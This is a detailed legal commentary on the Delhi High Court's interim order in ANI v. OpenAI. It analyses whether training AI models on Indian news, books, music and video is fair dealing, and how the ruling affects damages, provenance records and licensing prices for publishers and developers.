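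Intepat concludes that the order does not decide whether the defence covers pirated, paywalled or access-controlled sources. That is correct, but the order's reasoning favours developers more than this conclusion suggests. If the Explanation does not require a lawful copy of a book or an article, a pirated source does not automatically defeat the exception. Publishers would have to argue that using a pirated copy makes the dealing unfair. None of Justice Bansal's three fairness questions concerns how the defendant got its copy, but he framed them for ANI's case, and another judge could add one that does. A developer that downloads a pirated book has also avoided paying the shop price, and that loss is easier to prove than a missed licence fee.

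A publisher with a paywall might rely on Section 65A of the Copyright Act, which makes it an offence to get round an effective technological measure "with the intention of infringing" the owner's rights. But a developer could answer that it intended only to train a model, and that training is fair dealing and so not an infringement. If a court accepted this, the section would give publishers little protection against AI companies. Publishers might do better under Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which provides for compensation when someone copies data from a computer without its owner's permission, whether or not the copying infringes copyright.

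### The pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Justice Bansal contrasted OpenAI's conduct with part of Anthropic's in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by American authors against the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections known as shadow libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent central library was not.

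The July order describes Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic as distinguishing lawfully acquired books from copies taken from shadow libraries. That is accurate, but it omits a point useful to developers. Judge Alsup treated keeping the library and training on it as separate uses, and he found the training fair even though some of the books were pirated. IGAP Project, the think tank supporting OpenAI, contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, telling the Delhi court that OpenAI keeps no such library and uses its data only for training. Justice Bansal did not need to decide whether using data only for training would excuse taking it from a pirated source.

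The authors' claim over the pirated library never reached trial. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Judge Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement that month. It does not license future training and covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits, so many Indian titles in the same pirate collections probably did not qualify.

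*Kadrey v. Meta*, the other recent American training case that Justice Bansal quoted, is more lenient on this point. Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloading together with its purpose, which was training, and found it fair use on the evidence before him. An Indian publisher with proof of piracy would cite *Bartz*, and the developer would cite *Kadrey*. The July order gives no reason to prefer either on piracy.

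### Can a website refuse AI crawlers?

A website owner who wants to keep crawlers out usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file that lists crawlers by name and the pages they should not visit. Well-behaved crawlers read the file first and comply, but it cannot stop those that don't. The owner can also set the server to reject requests from crawlers it recognises, which works unless a crawler disguises its identity.

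Justice Bansal held ANI's failure to block crawlers against it, but only when assessing harm, as Legal 500 points out. He did not make blocking a legal requirement.

An injunction protects the applicant from future harm, so it was reasonable to ask whether ANI could now protect itself. ANI's silence in earlier years matters less, because OpenAI did not announce the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, or explain how to block it until August 2023. According to the dates in the July order, that was 16 months after GPT-4's training ended. Before the announcement, ANI could have tried to block Common Crawl's crawler, or crawlers in general, including those that bring readers from search engines, but it could not have blocked OpenAI's by name.

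OpenAI itself eventually blocked ANI's site. According to CMS, OpenAI keeps a blocklist for publishers that do not want it to train on their sites. Agrawal's *ANI Media v. Open AI* quotes the company's open letter of January 2024, which described training as fair use and the opt-out as "the right thing to do". On that view, OpenAI honours refusals voluntarily and could stop. Justice Bansal relied on the block without requiring OpenAI to promise to keep it in place.

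Agrawal argues that opt-outs help OpenAI against newer rivals, because it built its models before publishers began opting out. That is plausible, though rivals can still use older web archives. He also thinks that when the market leader offers an opt-out, other developers find it harder to argue that training needs no permission. This is less convincing, because a company can honour a request without being legally obliged to, and OpenAI expressly reserved its legal position when it blocked ANI's site.

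Legal 500 notes that no Indian statute gives legal force to a machine-readable refusal. The exception for electronic links does not apply where there is an express prohibition, but the clause does not specify whether a line in robots.txt is enough. That exception also matters more for retrieval than for training. Robots.txt is also unlikely to count as an effective technological measure under Section 65A. In December 2025, an American judge in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

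A refusal could still help an Indian publisher in court. If a developer ignored it, a judge could hardly tell the publisher to protect itself by blocking crawlers, as Justice Bansal in effect told ANI. The publisher could also argue that ignoring a clear refusal is unfair dealing, though the July order does not address this.

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Commercial developers can rely on this exception unless the owner has expressly reserved its rights, which for material online should be done in machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception that applies even when the owner has reserved its rights.

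The European rule is harsher on a publisher that does nothing. If Article 4 covers the training of language models, as is widely assumed, a publisher that has not reserved its rights would ordinarily lose its training claim. In Delhi, ANI's inaction only weakened its request for an injunction. Under the European rule, a reservation may also fail if software cannot read it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that builds image datasets, over a picture it had downloaded from an agency's website. The site's terms prohibited automated downloading, but in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that he had not shown software could have read that prohibition in 2021.

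Indian publishers therefore have good reason to state their refusals in robots.txt now, although the government's proposed compulsory licence would remove any right to refuse AI training on their work.

### Photographs and news video

The July order concerns "original literary works", which in ANI's case means articles and written interviews. Section 14 of the Copyright Act lists the owner's rights separately for other kinds of work:

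- For a photograph, which is an artistic work, the owner has the right to reproduce it in any material form.
- For a film, which includes news video, it is the right "to make a copy of the film".
- For a sound recording, it is the right to make "any other sound recording embodying it".

Since 2012 each of these rights has expressly included electronic storage. Justice Bansal's finding that storing an article reproduces it should therefore extend easily to pictures, video and recordings.

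Parliament also widened the fair dealing exception in 2012. Section 52(1)(a) had covered only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which include photographs but not films or sound recordings. It now covers "any work, not being a computer programme", so a company that trains a video or music generator can rely on the same provision as OpenAI. If the company restricts access to its files as tightly as OpenAI says it does, Justice Bansal's reading of "private" would cover it as well. The main dispute would be over fairness, which depends on the facts of each case.

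This matters to ANI, which sells edited video to television channels and audio clips to radio stations, as CMS notes. Its licence offer to OpenAI covered video and photographs as well as news text, but the examples in its suit are all of text. A claim over photographs or video would avoid some of the problems ANI faces with text. Under the Act, the author of a photograph is the person who takes it, and the author of a film is its producer, so ANI could own its video of an interview even if the person interviewed owned the words. The rule that nobody owns facts would also help the developer less, because the freedom to photograph a flood does not include a right to copy ANI's photograph of it.

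Proof of harm would depend on the type of picture. An editor who needs a photograph of yesterday's flood cannot honestly print a generated one, so demand for news pictures may remain fairly strong. Generated images could more easily replace general illustrations, such as a picture of a crowded market. Justice Bansal listed image creation among ChatGPT's functions but discussed only news articles when he considered competition.

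If a case involved video, a court would also have to decide whether ANI's YouTube videos are "freely available" in the sense that its articles were. Anyone can watch them for free, but YouTube's terms of service generally forbid downloading. The issue could arise even for a model that produces only text. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. If a developer saved the soundtracks to transcribe them, it stored copies, even though the model received only the words.

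Indian courts disagree about whether a video can infringe copyright in a film without duplicating the recording. In *Star India v. Leo Burnett*, the Bombay High Court held that making "a copy of the film" means duplicating the recording itself, so filming a similar scene again does not infringe. In *MRF v. Metro Tyres* (2019), the Delhi High Court instead judged films by the *R.G. Anand* test of overall similarity. A generated clip that closely imitates a news agency's footage might therefore infringe in Delhi but not in Mumbai.

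### The music industry

A recorded song usually contains three works: the lyrics, the composition and the sound recording. The record producer's right covers recordings that embody the original, so a generated song that only sounds similar probably does not infringe that right. The song may still infringe the composition. The copies that developers store for training are therefore especially important to record companies.

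The Indian Music Industry, the record producers' association, told Justice Bansal that AI companies get their copies from unlawful or unlicensed sources and that copying entire works cannot be fair. As an intervenor in ANI's suit, it could not put particular recordings before him, and he made no finding about music.

Some of his reasoning would help record companies, including his remark that lyrics are usually more creative than news. His finding that ChatGPT does not replace a news agency would be hard to extend to a program that generates background music, because such a program competes directly with companies that license that music. But he also quoted a passage from *Bartz* that would count against record companies, in which Judge Alsup likened the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Chhabria rejected that comparison in *Kadrey*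 and thought that a flood of generated works could seriously damage the market for the originals, but the authors in that case had produced too little evidence of such damage. Record companies would probably rely on that part of *Kadrey*, which the July order does not discuss.

Owners of material the order does not cover would need to file their own suit. Sudheendra wrote in *ANI v OpenAI* (April 2026) that ANI's case was the only Indian litigation so far on copyright and AI training. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), the Bombay High Court temporarily barred companies from using AI tools to imitate a singer's voice, but it did so to protect his personality rights, not the copyright in his recordings.

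### Book publishers

Books are literary works, so the July order's reading of Sections 14 and 52 applies to them. The Federation of Indian Publishers, like ANI, objected to commercial use and added that India has no exception for text and data mining. Justice Bansal found the existing research exception wide enough to cover OpenAI's training.

The Federation's members may still have a better case than ANI, because most books in copyright are not free online. A developer with the full text of a recent Indian novel must have bought it, licensed it or taken it from someone who had no right to share it. A publisher that could prove piracy would raise an issue that ANI's case did not. To prove it, the publisher would have to find out where the developer got the book. Finding the book in a well-known pirate collection would show only that the developer could have taken it from there.

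### The position for each kind of material

| Source or work | Position in the July order | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Articles free on the web | Storing them for training is provisionally fair dealing | Whether the appeal judges or the trial judge will agree |
| Paywalled articles | No ruling, because ANI alleged no breach of a paywall | Whether getting round a paywall makes the dealing unfair |
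| Pirated copies | The "infringing copy" condition applies only to computer programmes; ANI alleged no piracy | Whether a pirated source makes the dealing unfair |
| Sites that block crawlers | ANI's failure to block counted against an injunction | Whether a refusal has legal force |
| Photographs and video | No ruling | Whether training is fair where generated pictures compete with the originals |
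| Songs and sound recordings | No ruling, but a remark that lyrics are usually more creative than news | Whether training is fair where generated music competes with the originals |
| Books | No ruling on any book, but the same provisions apply as to articles | How the developer got the text, and whether sales suffered |

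## Can AI developers treat the order as permission to train on Indian news?

A High Court judge's provisional opinion now favours developers that want to train models on free Indian news articles, and no court order stops them from doing so. Some commentators read that as close to permission. The Hindustan Times op-ed *No news content for AI-training without licences* (7 August 2026) argues the opposite.

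Hindustan Times has a stake in the answer. HT Digital Streams, which runs the newspaper's website, belongs to the Digital News Publishers Association, which argued on ANI's side before Justice Bansal. *Top media houses join lawsuit against OpenAI* (Agrawal, 2025) reports that the company itself applied to intervene in January 2025, together with the association and the digital arms of the Indian Express group and NDTV. The op-ed therefore comes from one side of the case, though that does not make it wrong.

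### The op-ed's case for licences

The op-ed starts from the fact that the order is interim, and a judge hearing another publisher's suit need not follow the order. But the same limit applies to everything in it that helps publishers, so it cannot establish whether developers need licences.

The op-ed also correctly points out that the order upholds copyright in news that anyone may read for free, although this was not in dispute by then. A Hindustan Times report by Kakkar (2025) was headlined *No copyright in news that is freely available, OpenAI tells Delhi HC*, but the Delhi High Court's July order records that OpenAI did not dispute that such works are entitled to protection.

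The point also gives publishers only limited help, because a defendant needs fair dealing only if somebody owns the copyright. Justice Bansal quoted the Division Bench in *Bhandari* on the difference between the public domain and fair dealing defences. A defendant who says a work is in the public domain denies that anyone owns the copyright, whereas one who relies on Section 52 says the Act allows the use anyway.

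The judge also read Section 52 more broadly than publishers wanted. ANI argued that courts should interpret exceptions to copyright narrowly, but he held that the section "independently defines the rights/privileges of a user" and that courts should read it broadly. He relied partly on *CCH Canadian*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a user's right. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) welcomed the order's fair-dealing analysis as valuable and thinks *CCH Canadian* is its foundation. *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary on the Indian blog SpicyIP, praised the judge for emphasising user rights and preventing "copyright maximalism". If the appeal judges take the same approach, they will balance the interests of owners and users and will not presume that unlicensed copying is wrong.

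The op-ed's argument that ANI lost on its facts, so that a publisher with better proof could win an injunction, is more debatable. The headline of the LiveLaw commentary similarly calls the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The argument is right about outputs. ANI's claim about them failed on the evidence and not as a rule, as Intepat puts it, and a newspaper that could show ChatGPT closely copying its reports might well get an order against those answers.

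Better proof would help a publisher less on training, because Justice Bansal already took the storage of ANI's articles as given. The publisher would need evidence that undermined his finding of fairness, such as a fall in subscriptions that it could trace to ChatGPT.

Even then, the judge's concern for Indian developers and ChatGPT's users would count against an injunction for any publisher. But a newspaper that had never offered its archive to an AI company could argue more easily than ANI that money would not compensate it. exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* describes the order more cautiously, as one that does not declare all training on public material legal but "changes the immediate terrain" for publishers.

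Finally, the op-ed argues that the findings on storage and fair dealing are open to appeal, and ANI did appeal within weeks. But publishers benefit from one of the storage findings, that even a temporary copy counts as reproduction. If OpenAI persuaded a higher court otherwise, developers might not need the research exception for copies they soon delete. Publishers have more reason to challenge Justice Bansal's reading of the Explanation to Section 52(1)(a), under which only computer programmes have to be non-infringing copies.

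As a statement of law, the headline means that nobody may train on news without a licence, but Justice Bansal provisionally held that OpenAI could. It is still a legitimate demand to make in a policy debate. The summary below it is milder, advising developers not to violate copyright "based on misinterpretations" of the order, but it also assumes that unlicensed training violates copyright, which the parties dispute.

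Some headlines erred in the other direction. The title of Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train ChatGPT* presents a provisional finding as settled, although the rest of the headline adds that the court had declined interim relief.

### Readings that favour developers

Guadamuz comes closest to treating the order as permission. He writes on TechnoLlama that the judge was clear that training is legitimate as long as the copies were made legitimately, not taken from shadow libraries or from behind paywalls. A developer that crawls only the open web could read that as permission. Guadamuz's summary fairly explains why OpenAI won, but it is too simple as a general rule. Justice Bansal mentioned that the articles were freely available because ANI had alleged nothing worse. He also did not treat a legitimate source as enough. He went on to ask whether the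 dealing was fair, and another developer might not have OpenAI's answers to that question.

OpenAI's lawyers, Khaitan & Co (2026), called the ruling "precedent-setting", but it does not set a precedent in the strict legal sense. Bhalla and Singhal say the order reduces the commercial pressure on AI companies to take licences from Indian publishers, subject to the final judgment. That is probably true, but a company that goes without a licence may still turn out to have needed one.

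Rahul Govind, founder of the New Delhi firm IP Ahead, says in Asia IP's *Delhi HC's ruling in OpenAI copyright case* (2026) that the order does not exempt AI developers generally, because it is interim and depends on the facts of the case. He still considers it important because it separates training a model from what the model produces, and because it gives real weight to evidence of copying in outputs and of harm to the market. He advises AI companies to keep technical safeguards against word-for-word reproduction. This is sound advice, because Justice Bansal accepted evidence that OpenAI trains its models not to reproduce their training text, and a developer without such safeguards would lack one of the facts that helped OpenAI.

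On 31 July, the business daily Mint, which belongs to the same group as Hindustan Times, published *The Delhi high court ruling is unlikely to be the last word*, a column by two lawyers from Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas. They say the order gives developers no blanket immunity and does not prevent claims over outputs. They defend the refusal of an injunction as a narrow choice about who bears the risk until the suit ends, one that left ANI's rights intact. A wrong refusal, they argue, would deprive ANI of licence fees, which OpenAI could pay later, whereas the harm from a wrongly granted injunction would also reach users and other developers and might be harder to reverse.

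This is a good defence of the result, at least for the broader parts of ANI's request. It is also a strong reason not to treat the order as permission. Justice Bansal could leave ANI without an injunction partly because a court could make OpenAI pay later. A developer that trains in the meantime benefits from that reasoning, but may have to pay if the courts eventually decide against it.

### What a developer can rely on today

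The July order does not restrain OpenAI or any other developer from training on Indian news, and it gives developers a reasoned argument to put before another judge. How far it helps them will depend on how closely their practices match OpenAI's as Justice Bansal saw them. Intepat lists the facts behind the defence: temporary storage, a closed training process, no outside access to the stored text, freely available sources and no proof that ChatGPT replaces ANI's reports. It warns that the order does not clear a dataset built differently.

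Many developers work differently. A research group that publishes its scraped articles for others to train on can hardly call the copies private. A data broker that sells such a collection looks even more like the examination-paper publisher in *Jiwan*, which could not defend its copying by pointing to its customers' research. The broker's customer may keep the articles private, but it still has to explain why it bought them from someone who had no right to sell them.

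A start-up whose only product is a daily news digest would have trouble showing that it does not compete with news agencies, because Justice Bansal relied on the many things ChatGPT does that a news agency does not. A company that releases a model for anyone to download does not release its training text, but outsiders can test the model without the company's filters. If they extract whole articles, a court may doubt that the company kept the text to itself.

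### Damages for past copying

Refusing a temporary injunction does not make the conduct lawful in the meantime. As Mondaq's *India's First AI Copyright Ruling* notes, ANI's suit also seeks damages and a permanent injunction, and the July order decides neither.

If the courts hold that training is not fair dealing, the ruling will ordinarily apply to copies developers have already made. In *Assistant Commissioner of Income Tax v. Saurashtra Kutch Stock Exchange* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a court interpreting the law declares what the law has always meant. The Supreme Court can limit a ruling to future conduct but rarely does, so it would be risky for developers to count on that.

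Reliance on the July order would be a poor defence to a claim for damages. Section 55 of the Copyright Act protects a defendant from damages if it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the work was in copyright. (The owner can still get an injunction and a share of the profits from selling infringing copies.) A developer that thought the Act allowed its copying still knew, or should have known, that the articles were in copyright, because the order itself treats free articles as protected.

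The order may help developers more against other claims. Section 58 treats infringing copies as the copyright owner's property and lets the owner sue for conversion, or wrongful dealing with that property. But the owner cannot recover on that claim if the defendant had reasonable grounds to believe the copies did not infringe. Section 63 makes it a crime to infringe knowingly, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company knew it was infringing if it had followed a High Court judge's reasoning.

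The order could also reduce the damages a developer owes. Under the Delhi High Court's 2022 intellectual-property rules, a judge assessing damages considers how deliberate or careless the infringement was, how long it lasted, the profits the owner lost and the licence fee the owner might have earned. While the July order stands, a developer can cite it as a sign of good faith. If an appeal court reversed the order, that argument would not apply to copies made afterwards.

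The likely amount is hard to predict because Indian courts have not yet decided what training on news is worth. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, without proof of loss, which helps to explain why Anthropic paid so much to settle *Bartz*. Indian copyright law has no equivalent, so a judge in Delhi would more probably start from a reasonable licence fee. ANI asked OpenAI for $7.5 million, but that would be a poor guide to what a small developer owed, because it was an opening price for one of the world's largest AI companies and covered pictures and video as well as text.

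Even modest fees could add up. For example, a start-up in Bengaluru might copy articles from 150 newspapers in January 2027, and the Supreme Court might rule against training without a licence in late 2030. If a judge valued each newspaper's text at a hypothetical 6 lakh rupees (600,000), the start-up would owe 9 crore rupees (90 million) before interest and legal costs. OpenAI could easily pay that, but the start-up might have to close.

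Many of the newspapers would probably have missed the three-year limit on claims for damages, so a publisher that wants to protect its claim cannot wait for ANI's case to end. But the limit might not fully protect the start-up. If it had kept the articles on its servers, a publisher could argue that the infringement continued for as long as it stored them. Any new copies it made for later models would also start a new three-year period.

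### Records of where the text came from

So far, the gaps in the evidence have hurt ANI more than OpenAI, but at a trial the developer may have to prove more. Justice Bansal quoted the Canadian court's statement in *CCH* that a defendant has to prove that its dealing was fair. Indian evidence law also puts the burden of proving a fact on the party that has special knowledge of it, and usually only the developer knows what it collected and what it did with the text.

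A useful record would show each page's web address, the date the crawler fetched it, whether it was free to read and what the site's robots.txt file contained that day. It would also show which models the developer trained on the page, who could open the stored file and when the developer deleted it. For text from a supplier, the developer should keep the contract and ask for the supplier's own records.

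For this, the developer can store a hash of each article instead of the article itself. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and the developer can later compare it with the hash of an article that a publisher claims to own. An ordinary hash shows only whether two texts are identical, so the developer would also need to record how it cleaned the text before computing the hash.

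With records like these, a developer could show that it had not accessed paywalled pages, and could limit any damages to the articles it had copied. It could also find a publisher's articles and leave them out of the next training run, which would be difficult if it had kept only one large file of mixed text.

Records can also help a developer's opponents in court. A full log from OpenAI would have given ANI the list of copied articles it lacked. A developer with doubtful sources may therefore be tempted to keep no records, but that is risky once it expects a lawsuit. An Indian judge may presume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case, and deliberately destroying records would look worse. A developer that wants European customers will need at least some of this information anyway, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there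 to publish a summary of their training content, including the main websites they scraped.

### Businesses that only deploy a model

Many companies use AI without training a model. A bank, for example, may build a customer-service chatbot that sends customers' questions to a model on OpenAI's servers and displays the answers. The bank has not collected news articles for training, so it does not need the research exception for OpenAI's copies. A publisher with a training claim would ordinarily sue OpenAI.

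But under Section 51 of the Copyright Act, people who did not make an infringing copy still infringe if they sell it, distribute it for trade or import it into India. This would matter to the bank only if a court treated the trained model as an infringing copy, and then mainly if the bank had downloaded the model to its own computers. The English court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, though Getty has permission to appeal. The Munich court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the models had memorised song lyrics.

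The chatbot's answers are a greater risk. If the bank's chatbot displayed a substantial part of a news article, a publisher could sue the bank for communicating it to the public, even though OpenAI made the model. Justice Bansal's fair-dealing finding would not help the bank because it covers only private copies. Section 51 also covers anyone who, for profit, permits a place to be used for an infringing communication, unless they did not know and had no reasonable grounds to believe that it infringed. A publisher might argue that a website or an app is such a place. If that argument succeeded, a business that had ignored a complaint about an answer would be in a weaker position than one that had removed the answer.

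The bank is unlikely to face such a claim, because answers to questions about lost cards rarely contain news reports. The risk is much higher for a company whose app fetches newspaper pages each morning and summarises them with a model the company pays to use. That company chooses the sources and sells the summaries, so it would have to defend the retrieval as its own act. If it also trained the model further on news articles, it would be a developer with respect to the copies made for that training.

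A deployer can pass some of the risk back to the developer by contract. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend its business customers against copyright claims and pay the resulting costs, and Microsoft and Google have made similar promises. They generally exclude claims over material the customer supplied and cases where the customer switched off the safety filters, so they would protect the bank better than the news app. They also would not keep the service running if a court ordered the developer to withdraw a model, so a company that depends on one model should test a replacement in advance.

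## What does the order do to news licensing in India?

On 3 October 2024, nearly seven weeks before its suit first came to court, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to all the video, images, photographs and news it owned or controlled for $7.5 million, but OpenAI did not take it. In the Delhi High Court's July order, Justice Bansal took the offer as a sign that damages could compensate ANI for any loss. Similarly, ANI wanted the court to direct OpenAI to take a licence, which suggested to Ramanujan that money would satisfy ANI.

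### The risk of naming a price

Publishers that would rather negotiate than sue usually start by asking for a fee, but Intepat warns that an earlier licence quotation may undercut a later claim that damages are inadequate. A publisher that refuses to name a price has a better argument for an injunction but is unlikely to get a deal.

A publisher can reduce the risk by negotiating on the express condition that any admissions will not be used as evidence. Indian law excludes admissions made on that condition in civil cases. The publisher can also leave its own letters out of its court papers. ANI filed the letter with its plaint, presumably to show that OpenAI knew ANI expected payment. A publisher can also quote for something narrow, such as one year's access to recent text, and attach conditions that money does not replace, such as credit for its reporters.

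These precautions have limits, because a publisher that claims damages still has to put a figure on its loss. The Broadband India Forum argued that ANI's damages claim was itself a reason to refuse an injunction. That argument goes too far, since most copyright owners who sue ask for both remedies.

ANI could also argue that the letter does not measure its whole loss. If other developers see OpenAI, the biggest buyer, get the text for free, ANI will struggle to charge them, and those lost sales would be hard to quantify. Justice Bansal did not consider this.

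### Do licences sold elsewhere prove harm?

In a column for Mint, lawyers from Nishith Desai Associates and Resolüt Partners draw the opposite conclusion from the licensing evidence. They argue that a market for news content exists because OpenAI licenses it from Axios, Vox Media and the Financial Times, and that copyright protects an owner's ability to sell in that market. On their view, ANI lost a licensing fee even if it lost no subscribers.

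On appeal, ANI can point to an inconsistency in the order. Justice Bansal counted the offer when he asked whether money could compensate ANI, but not when he asked whether OpenAI's use had damaged ANI's interests. If the offer is evidence of what the content is worth, it seems relevant to both. OpenAI would answer that an offer nobody accepted shows only what the seller hoped to get.

OpenAI can also reply, with good authority, that counting a lost licence fee as harm is circular. In *CCH Canadian*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether a dealing is fair. Otherwise, owners could shrink the exception by offering licences for uses it already allows. The American judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* likewise refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm.

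Some authorities weigh against OpenAI. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which the Indian Music Industry cited in Delhi, an American judge held in February 2025 that harm to a potential market for AI training data counts. But Ross was building a rival legal search tool, which makes it a less sympathetic defendant than OpenAI. The Mint column adds that Australia and New Zealand consider the availability of licences when they assess fairness. India's Copyright Act has no list of fairness factors, so the Division Bench could rule either way.

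The column's other evidence is weaker. It values the training rights in *Bartz* at about $3,113 per work, but that is roughly the sum per book in Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies, not a fee for training. The figure is a poor guide to the price of a training licence for a book, and even less useful for a 300-word news report.

LiveLaw errs in the opposite direction when it reports that the court found ANI could not show a real licensing market. Justice Bansal made no such finding, and his remark about the cost of multiple licences was about what developers can afford. LiveLaw's underlying complaint is still fair, because if the difficulty of licensing millions of works excuses the copying, developers have little reason to help build a system that would make licensing easier.

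OpenAI has signed around 20 licensing deals with publishers, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Those deals show that a large developer can afford some licences, but not that it, let alone a start-up, could afford one from every website it copies.

### The deals so far

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a trade tracker, lists more than 40 agreements worldwide, but for most of them, at most one party has confirmed the deal. Few Indian publishers have announced a deal, and the two best-known Indian deals have no published price.

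The Indian Express Group has an agreement with OpenAI, although its digital arm applied in January 2025 to join the case against the company. The Indian Express announced that ChatGPT will show summaries or excerpts of the group's journalism in answer to relevant questions, name the source and link to the original article. The agreement begins with The Indian Express, The Financial Express and the group's business titles, and covers live reporting and archives in seven languages. The two companies will also explore using OpenAI's technology within the group for tasks such as translation and archive search. The Indian Express did not mention a fee or a right to train AI models on its journalism in the announcement.

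The other is The Times of India, which Google included in a pilot programme of AI partnerships in December 2025, according to the trade magazine Digiday. The programme also included Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian. The Times of India belongs to the Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA) but did not join its intervention against OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Faces Copyright Lawsuit in India as Media Firms Claim Content Misuse*.

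There is no comparably prominent example of an Indian developer buying a licence from a newspaper. Justice Bansal was especially concerned about what licences would cost Indian developers, but there are few Indian prices to test that concern against.

Prices for news licences are easier to find outside India. Storyboard18's *Big Tech vs. Publishers*, published in January 2026, gives the reported sums for the two large American deals in the table. OpenAI's announcement of 18 November 2026 describes the scope of the French deal.

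| Publisher | AI company | What the deal covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | Summaries and excerpts with links, from live and archived reports | None announced |
| The Times of India | Google | A pilot AI partnership | None announced |
| Le Figaro | OpenAI | Summaries and excerpts with links, from current and archived reports | None announced |
| The New York Times | Amazon | Summaries and short excerpts in Amazon's products, and training | At least $20–25 million a year |
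| News Corp | OpenAI | Current and archived content, to answer questions and improve OpenAI's products | More than $250 million over five years |

The Indian and French deals with OpenAI are very similar, and both cover what ChatGPT shows its users. Of the deals in the table, only Amazon's expressly pays for training. Publishers should therefore be careful about citing the others as proof that developers buy training rights. Those deals are better evidence that developers will offer publishers money or readers in exchange for fresh reports to use in AI answers.

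Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who worked with news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. He said Google signs a handful more, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. If that pattern holds in India, most Indian publishers can expect no offer from OpenAI, whatever the courts decide.

*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. ANI could do the same, though its position is weaker than it was before July.

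In Storyboard18, the brand consultant Rishi Sen estimates that AI companies paid Indian publishers 75–200 crore rupees (750 million to 2 billion) in 2025 and would pay 200–500 crore in 2026. His ranges are very wide, and they predate the July order. The $7.5 million that ANI asked of one company was about 63 crore rupees at the October 2024 exchange rate, which is most of Sen's low estimate for the entire Indian market in 2025.

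Sen also thinks a chatbot with a million monthly users could afford $0.5–3 million a year for all its news licences. A developer of that size could not have afforded ANI's price. He puts the cost at only about 0.5% to 2% of revenue for the few AI companies that license news on a large scale. If he is roughly right, Justice Bansal's worry about unviable costs is more convincing for a small Indian developer than for OpenAI.

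### How the odds at trial affect the price

AI developers pay for permission to train on news mainly to avoid the risk of losing in court. The July order reduces that risk, so the price they will pay might fall. An example with invented numbers illustrates by how much.

Suppose a developer wants to train on ten years of a Hindi newspaper's articles, all free to read online. If it copies them without a licence, the newspaper will sue. If the newspaper wins, the developer will pay 10 crore rupees (100 million) in damages and spend 2 crore removing the articles and retraining its model. Each side will spend 1 crore on lawyers, whoever wins.

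Before the order, both sides thought the developer had a 50% chance of losing. Going without a licence would have cost the developer 7 crore on average: half of 12 crore, plus 1 crore in lawyers' fees. It should therefore have been willing to pay up to 7 crore for a licence. The newspaper could expect 5 crore in damages, less 1 crore in fees, so it should have accepted anything above 4 crore.

After the order, both sides put the newspaper's chance of winning at 20%. The developer now expects to lose only 2.4 crore plus its fees, and the newspaper expects to gain 2 crore minus its fees.

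| | 50% chance that the developer loses | 20% chance that the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer would pay to train | 7 crore | 3.4 crore |
| Least the newspaper would accept | 4 crore | 1 crore |
| Most the developer would pay for live access, per year | 2 crore | 2 crore |

The most the developer would pay is now less than the least the newspaper would have accepted before July. The developer would still pay something, partly to avoid a lawsuit it expected to win, but that helps only a newspaper that can afford to sue. A small weekly that clearly could not afford 1 crore in fees would have little to bargain with at either probability.

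The last row covers a different product, daily news for the developer's chatbot, which the developer expects to bring in an extra 2 crore a year from subscribers. The newspaper has put its new articles behind a paywall. Winning the case about training would not give the developer access to them, because fair dealing excuses copying but does not oblige anyone to supply the text. The most the developer would pay for access is therefore the same whether or not it wins. This also applies to an archive that the developer has no other way to read.

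Live access could still become cheaper for other reasons. If three rival newspapers publish the same story for free, the chatbot can use their versions instead, although it is also undecided whether it may fetch and summarise those without a licence.

The odds of losing also differ between developers. OpenAI's November filing, described in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026), relies on a second defence that is available only for copying abroad. Suppose each side has an even chance on fair dealing, and OpenAI's territorial defence has a 60% chance of success. OpenAI loses only if both defences fail, a 20% chance (50% × 40%). An Indian start-up that copied the same articles in Bengaluru would face a 50% chance of losing, and so would be willing to pay two and a half times as much for the same licence.

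These prices could rise again quickly. If the Division Bench rejects Justice Bansal's reading of the research exception, even provisionally, a developer that refused to pay 4 crore in November might agree to pay it the next spring.

### What publishers can still sell or withhold

News agencies have the most to gain from selling speed. ANI's subscribers receive its reports through a private feed before publishing them, so a developer that waits for the public version always gets the news later. Getting election results or a company's earnings even a few minutes earlier may be worth paying for.

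It is harder for ANI than for a newspaper to keep its reports from AI companies, because ANI's subscribers also publish them. When it renews their contracts, ANI could require subscribers to block AI crawlers, perhaps in return for a lower fee. The contracts already forbid resale, so a newspaper that licenses its website to an AI company should leave out the ANI stories or get ANI's consent.

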